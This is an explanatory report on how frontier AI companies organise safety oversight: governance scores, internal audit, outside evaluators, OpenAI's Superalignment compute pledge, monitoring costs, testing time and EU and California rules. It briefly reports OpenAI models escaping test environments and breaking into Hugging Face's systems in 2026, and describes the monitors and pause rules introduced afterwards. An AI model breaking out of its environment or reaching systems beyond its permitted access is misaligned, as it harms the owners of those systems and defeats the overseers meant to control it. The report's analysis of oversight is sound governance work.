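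These scores rate companies' written frameworks, which may not match what the companies do. Meta and Amazon got 0% for internal audit because their frameworks do not commit internal auditors to examining AI risks, although Schuett found that all the big technology companies seem to have such auditors. A company can also write a good framework and ignore it. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates that did well on governance, so G42's scores deserve some caution.

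### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

OpenAI's closest competitors scored as follows:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance overall | 35% | 49% | 12% | 15% | 16% |
| Executive risk officer | 0% | 75% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Board risk committee | 90% | 25% | 10% or less | 10% or less | 10% or less |
| Oversight body outside the board | 0% | 75% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
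| Internal audit | 0% | 25% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| External audit | 50% | 75% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the May 2025 version of its policy, which SaferAI scored, this officer approved decisions to train or release certain models and made sure that safety work had enough resources. The officer had more power than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which can only make recommendations. Staff could report policy violations to the officer anonymously, and complaints about the officer could go to the board.

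The researchers could not tell whether the officer belonged to the line that makes decisions or the one that challenges them. In October 2024 Anthropic had given the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was also its chief science officer. A founder has more influence than a hired head of safety would. But a chief science officer who approves new models is partly judging the research division's work, so the arrangement raises much the same concern as OpenAI's.

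Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members own no shares in the company and choose some of its directors. The company consulted the trust on changes to the policy and sent it reports on models' capabilities and safeguards before release. The trust could not block a release under the policy. Its power came from choosing directors, which suited slow disagreements about the company's direction better than a dispute over an imminent launch. Anthropic replaced this version of the policy in February 2026, and the scores do not cover the new one.

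Google DeepMind's framework leaves reviews to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" without identifying them. Its parent company, Alphabet, has internal auditors and a large compliance staff, so DeepMind's actual checks may be better than the 12% figure suggests. But an employee who read only the framework would not know where to take an objection. Meta says more about how it decides on releases and mentions a leadership team, but offers little recourse to anyone who disagrees with that team. It consults outside experts "where relevant," and the managers under review decide when that is.

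xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, promises to protect whistleblowers, including those who go to government agencies about imminent threats, and scored 75% for this. OpenAI scored 25%. xAI scored 0% for regular reporting of risks to senior managers and the board. Its staff may therefore have better protection when they take a concern outside than a routine way to raise it inside.

xAI also shows what can happen when nobody independent guards a promise. A draft of its framework set limits on dangerous capabilities. In July 2025 it released a model, Grok 4, that exceeded the draft's limits in cybersecurity tests, and the final framework, published in August, no longer contained them. xAI also released Grok 4 without the report on test results that it had committed to publishing. A risk officer who answered to the board might not have stopped the launch, but somebody would at least have had to explain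 the change to that officer.

### Three lines in an AI company

Schuett has proposed dividing these duties among three lines. In an AI company, the first line would run from the researchers who lead projects up to the executive in charge of research or products. The second line would advise and challenge the first, under a chief risk officer who reports to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. Internal auditors would be the third line.

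Under this plan, Chen would head OpenAI's first line, so the July reorganization placed much of the company's second line inside the first. Critics of the model have found a similar weakness in banks, where risk staff who work too closely with profit-seekers can come to share their attitude to risk.

When Schuett wrote, neither the big technology companies nor the smaller AI laboratories appeared to use the three lines of defense model, although 75% of respondents to a worldwide survey of internal auditors said their organizations did. The little evidence that the model helps concerns its third line, internal audit. In a survey of chief auditors at 37 German multinationals, managers of business units that had been audited perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of other units. This finding is about managers' perceptions and doesn't show whether anything became safer.

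### Proposals for internal audit

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, explain what such auditors could do. A chief audit executive would propose a yearly plan based on the company's main risks, and the board would approve it. The auditors would report to the board, which would give it information that had not passed through the research division. They could work at three levels:

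| Level | What auditors check | How fast the findings go out of date | Disruption to releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Dangerous capabilities, and whether filters block harmful answers | Fast | High |
| System | Access controls, logs, monitoring and response to incidents | Moderately | Medium |
| Governance | Who decides, who can object and how concerns reach the board | Slowly | Low |

AI companies already pay outside specialists to test individual models, but Gomez and colleagues found little sign that anyone checks the other two levels across a whole company, or the risks from models that staff use before release. The escapes at OpenAI in 2026 were mostly system-level failures. An auditor who had tried to get out of the test environment, or checked whether anyone was reading its logs, might have found the weakness first.

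Governance findings stay accurate for a long time only if companies rarely change their structure. OpenAI changed who oversaw safety twice between March and July 2026. An audit finished in February would have described a reporting line to Altman that ended a month later. An AI company should probably audit its governance after every reorganization as well as once a year.

Model audits are also difficult to time. Major models come out about every 110 days, so more than three would be released between yearly audits. Auditing every release would keep the findings current but could delay each launch. Gomez and colleagues suggest different schedules for different levels, with quick reviews when something changes.

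The company must also decide who does the work. Its own employees can see sensitive material with less risk of leaks, but they may be reluctant to criticize founders who still run the company. An outside firm is more independent, but the company may be unwilling to show it unreleased models. Gomez and colleagues favor a compromise in which an in-house chief audit executive brings in outside specialists and gives each only the access their task requires. For example, a specialist could examine a model in a secure room without being able to copy it.

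The EU's code of practice requires companies that sign it to assign someone to check how well they manage the most serious risks, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. Companies can choose an internal audit department, an outside firm or someone else to do the checking.

### Outside evaluators

The outside specialists who test models include METR, which looks for dangerous capabilities, and Apollo Research, which looks for deception, according to Gomez and colleagues. Some companies also promise outside reviews of how well they follow their own frameworks. Anthropic's 2025 policy provided for such a review about once a year, but the review covered only whether the company had followed its procedures, not whether those procedures kept risks low.

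Outside evaluators have other employers, so the AI company's research chief cannot hold back their promotions. But the company may still be able to influence what they publish. In SaferAI's study, none of the twelve companies had promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

An evaluator who expects the company to decide whether to rehire them also has some reason to be tactful. A company could reduce that pressure by fixing the length of an agreement in advance and letting only the board end it early. It could also let evaluators work alongside its staff for months at a time, where they would learn things a visitor would miss, such as which test results staff argued about.

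## What resources do AI companies give safety, and who decides?

Safety researchers and outside evaluators need money from an AI company, but also compute (the processor time used to train, run and test models), colleagues with the right skills, and enough days with a model before its release. More of one rarely makes up for a shortage of another. Suppose testing whether a model can break into computer networks takes four engineers, 10,000 hours of processor time and 15 working days. If the company allows only five days, paying the engineers more doesn't help. If the company has already booked all its processors to train the next model, extra money may not help either, because new chips can take months to arrive.

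Safety teams also compete for compute with the product teams they check, because both often want the same chips. In a refinery, by contrast, an inspector and a shift supervisor do not need the same equipment at the same time. Whoever assigns the chips at an AI company therefore has power over the safety team, even without setting anyone's pay.

### What counts as safety?

No leading AI company appears to publish a regular, audited figure for how much of its compute, staff or money goes to safety. To publish one, a company would first have to decide what to count as safety.

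The hardest case is training a model to follow instructions. In one common method, people compare a model's answers, and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. A model trained this way is less likely to do something its user did not want, and it can learn to refuse dangerous requests. It is also much easier to sell. Suppose a company uses 1,000 units of compute on research in a year:

| Activity | Compute used | Safety, narrowly defined? | Safety, broadly defined? |
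|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | 20 | Yes | Yes |
| Research on controlling future models | 30 | Yes | Yes |
| Training models to follow instructions | 200 | No | Yes |
| All other training and experiments | 750 | No | No |
| **Safety's share** | | **5%** | **25%** |

The company could honestly report either percentage, and it could switch from the first to the second without reassigning any chips. The shares also depend on what the company counts in the total. If it includes another 1,000 units used to answer customers' questions, the shares fall to 2.5% and 12.5%.

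One possible test is whether the company would have done the work anyway for commercial reasons. It would have done most of the instruction training. If a tenth of that training served only to make the model refuse dangerous requests, the company could add 20 units to the narrow figure and report 7%. But outsiders can't easily check a company's estimate of what it would otherwise have done. Publishing the rows of the table would be simpler, and readers could then apply their own definition and see which rows grew from year to year.

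Safety staff are also hard to count, since an engineer may spend one day a week on a safety filter and the rest on the product it protects. OpenAI's July 2026 decision to put its safety teams inside the research division probably makes counting harder. The more safety researchers help plan ordinary training, the less clear it is which of their hours are safety work.

### The Superalignment pledge

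OpenAI made the best-known promise of compute for safety in July 2023, when it announced its Superalignment team. It promised to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to the team's work over four years.

Based on accounts from about six people familiar with the Superalignment team's work, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team never received a separate allocation. It got its chips through the company's regular compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and its share never came close to 20%. Researchers at OpenAI could also request "flex" compute for new projects that came up between budget meetings. Senior managers routinely turned down the Superalignment team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part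 in the decisions.

The public promise therefore had little effect on how OpenAI divided its chips. Executives who also had to supply other research and products decided each request for chips, much as NASA's programs decided how much safety work to buy.

The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one of Kahn's sources said the compute shortage kept the team from pursuing its more ambitious ideas. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and Leike wrote that "sometimes we were struggling for compute." OpenAI then disbanded the team of about 25 and reassigned its members.

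Kahn's sources disagreed about when the trouble started. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted as a board member to fire Sam Altman and Altman returned within days. Another said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. The sources agreed that Sutskever was the only team member with enough influence to argue successfully for its share. If so, the team's budget was hardly protected, because the pledge depended on one person's standing with the chief executive.

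All of these sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Some of the sources feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. At the time, OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back shares from former employees who criticized it, which gave people who knew whether OpenAI was keeping its promise a strong financial reason to stay quiet. Altman said he had not known about this provision, that OpenAI had never used it and that the company was changing the paperwork.

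### Did OpenAI break its promise?

OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the 20%, so it is unclear how much compute the team was due and when. One of Kahn's sources described three possible readings: 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year for four years, or just 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

According to Tech Brew, a 2026 investigation by the *New Yorker* found that the team got only about 1% to 2% of the company's compute, on its oldest hardware. That share would have been far too little under the first two readings but would have met the third. Nobody could have proved in early 2024 that OpenAI had missed its target, but disbanding the team meant that it would never receive the rest.

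The pledge also covered only a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. That amount is fixed, so it becomes a smaller share as the company's compute grows. If OpenAI later had ten times as much compute, the pledged amount would equal 2% of it. People often assume the pledge covered more. The Next Web, for example, describes it as 20% of the company's compute.

After Leike's resignation, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the company had to keep "elevating" its safety work, and they put more emphasis on testing current models. US senators asked that summer whether OpenAI still planned to honor the pledge. The company answered that the pledge had always meant safety work across the whole company, not one team. Under that definition, the company in the table would already exceed 20% if it counted instruction training, even if its researchers working on future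 models received nothing more.

OpenAI does not appear to have published how much of the pledged compute it has used, or for what. The four years end in July 2027. If the company said then that it had kept its promise, the statement would mean little without a definition of safety work.

The departures may have done more harm than the shortage of chips, because a company can restore a compute budget in a quarter but may need years to replace a group that has learned to work together on an unusual problem. Fortune (2024) named eight other researchers who had left by that August, including co-founder John Schulman.

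### Monitoring as a running cost

After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI expanded its automatic monitoring of models in training and testing. In August it reported, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that the monitoring uses compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored. Inference means running a model, as opposed to updating it during training. The 20% figure is unrelated to the one in the Superalignment pledge. OpenAI will not bill customers for the extra cost, according to *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026).

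The percentage applies only to monitored work. If a company uses 1,000 units of compute to run its models and monitors the work done with 300 of those units, the monitoring takes about 60 units, or 6% of the total. OpenAI also notes that the amount varies a lot from one kind of work to another. None of this compute goes to research on how to control future models.

Tying safety spending to the work that needs it still has an advantage over a pledge. Monitoring is compulsory for the riskiest training and tests, so a manager who wants to run more of them has to find the compute for more monitoring, and the safety team doesn't have to argue for it each quarter. This protects only safeguards that already exist and are compulsory, whereas the Superalignment team was supposed to look for new ones.

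The new system also gives staff limited authority to stop work. If the monitors detect a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. The teams are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI's rule therefore stops the work when a discussion is unresolved, whereas long discussions at Credit Suisse gave traders more time.

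Stopping one kind of work may also disrupt a company less than managers fear. On August 7 OpenAI moved Astra, then unreleased, into more secure systems because it might have dangerous hacking abilities. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* gives the company's own figures for the following week. The number of processors assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that Astra-class work had used about a quarter of the processors being compared, and that total use fell by only about 2%.

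OpenAI lost time on its most advanced model but kept using its chips. The figures do not show how much of the freed compute went to safety research, but OpenAI moved safety and alignment work into the secure systems first, which gave those researchers priority. A similar rule could have helped the Superalignment team after 2023.

### Testing time

Testing time before a release is also a resource, and the product schedule can shorten it. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Testers had six months with GPT-4, released in 2023, but sometimes less than a week with newer models. One tester called the change "reckless," according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. Asked about the story, OpenAI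 pointed to its newly updated Preparedness Framework, said its safety work was still rigorous, and suggested that the description was unfair.

If each working day of testing has a 5% chance of finding a hidden fault in a model, five days have a 23% chance of finding it, 20 days have a 64% chance, and 120 days, or about six months, have a more than 99% chance. Real tests probably find the obvious faults first, so later days would add less than in this calculation. A fault found on the last day before a launch also leaves no time for a repair.

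Companies can reasonably shorten some tests. A company that has automated a test can run in an afternoon what took its staff weeks in 2023, if it gives the testers enough compute. A small update to a model also needs less checking than a new model. These reasons apply less well to tests in which outside experts spend weeks trying to misuse a model, because those depend on people's time. OpenAI could settle much of the argument over shorter testing by publishing how many days each group of testers had with each model.

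Frequent releases add to the pressure, since a six-month test would still be running when the next major model was due. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the kinds of tests models go through before release, but its chapter on assessing risks sets no minimum number of days for them.

In 2026, OpenAI began to let safety requirements delay its work. That summer, it paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in mid-August. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document a training run's safety before continuing it. On November 18, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* acknowledged that stricter requirements were slowing the company's releases.

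The change matters when testing runs late. A launch that depends on passing a test has to wait, as GPT-6.1 Astra's did, whereas a fixed launch date leaves testers only whatever time remains. But the same company sets both the requirement and the launch date, so it can relax the requirement to meet the date. Outsiders would need the planned and actual launch dates for each model, including those released on time, to judge how much the company's requirements slow releases.

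### What the law requires

*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) reports that the EU's code of practice requires companies that sign it to give their risk management teams appropriate resources and keep those teams independent. These resources cover staff, money, information and compute, and the company's management body is responsible for overseeing how the company allocates them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the code's safety chapter. Meta has not, and must show in some other way that it meets the underlying law.

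The code is more specific about the people who test models. They should have adequate compute, staff and engineering support, and enough access to the model to test it properly. The code recommends giving them at least 20 business days with a model before release. The company should normally also bring in independent outside evaluators and give them adequate resources, unless the new model is similar to or safer than one already assessed.

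Twenty business days is several times what some of OpenAI's testers reportedly had in 2025. But the twenty days are a recommendation, and the main duty requires only "appropriate" resources, with no set percentage or number of staff. The European Commission was due to begin enforcing these rules in August 2026. To enforce the resource duty, it would have to judge whether a team was too small for a particular model. It could start with evidence that doesn't require that judgment, such as a list of tests that staff asked to run but could not, with the reasons.

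California's law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. They must also report serious incidents, send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and let staff raise concerns anonymously. Kodama and Chen's summary of the law lists no duty to provide a minimum amount of money, staff, compute or testing time.

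The law can still make a voluntary promise binding. If a company wrote into its framework that safety research would get 20% of its compute, California could fine it for falling short. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is small compared with what the company could save. A company that spent $5 billion a year on compute could free up $900 million by cutting safety's share from 20% to 2%.

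This gives companies a reason to leave numbers out of their frameworks, since a company can't break a numerical commitment it never made. A legislature could avoid this by requiring every large developer to publish its safety resources in a standard format, without requiring any particular amount.

### Should safety get a fixed share?

In 2023, a group of researchers that included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of modern AI, called on large companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use.

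The economic case for a required share is fairly strong. A company that finds a better way to control its models pays for the research, but competitors and the public get much of the benefit, so companies left to themselves will probably spend too little. A company that spends more on safety than its rivals also has less compute for its next product. If all of them had to spend the same share, none would fall behind for this reason. A share also grows with the company, unlike OpenAI's fixed amount.

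The counting problem makes the proposal much weaker in practice. Under the narrow definition, the company in the earlier table would have to raise its safety work from 50 units of compute to 333, almost seven times as much. Under the broad definition, it already has 250 and needs only 83 more. It could reach that total by reclassifying some of its other training, such as work to reduce factual errors, which would cost far less than overhauling its research.

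A sudden sevenfold increase might also be wasted, because there may not be enough experienced researchers to use it well. The proposal covers only research, so a company could meet it and still give its testers five days with a new model.

There is no good evidence for spending a third on safety rather than a tenth or a half. Nobody has compared harm at AI companies that spend different shares, and that won't be possible until the companies disclose what they spend. The figure is best understood as a judgment that safety deserves effort on roughly the same scale as making models more capable.

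A smaller, narrowly defined reserve would be easier to check. Suppose the company set aside 5% of its processors for dangerous-capability tests and research on future models, and only the head of safety could assign them. The safety team could lend any it wasn't using to other teams for a week at a time, so few would sit idle. The research chief could still refuse the team extra processors, but would need the board's consent to take back the reserved ones. The company's scheduling software would record how many processors the safety team had used, so the board could check.
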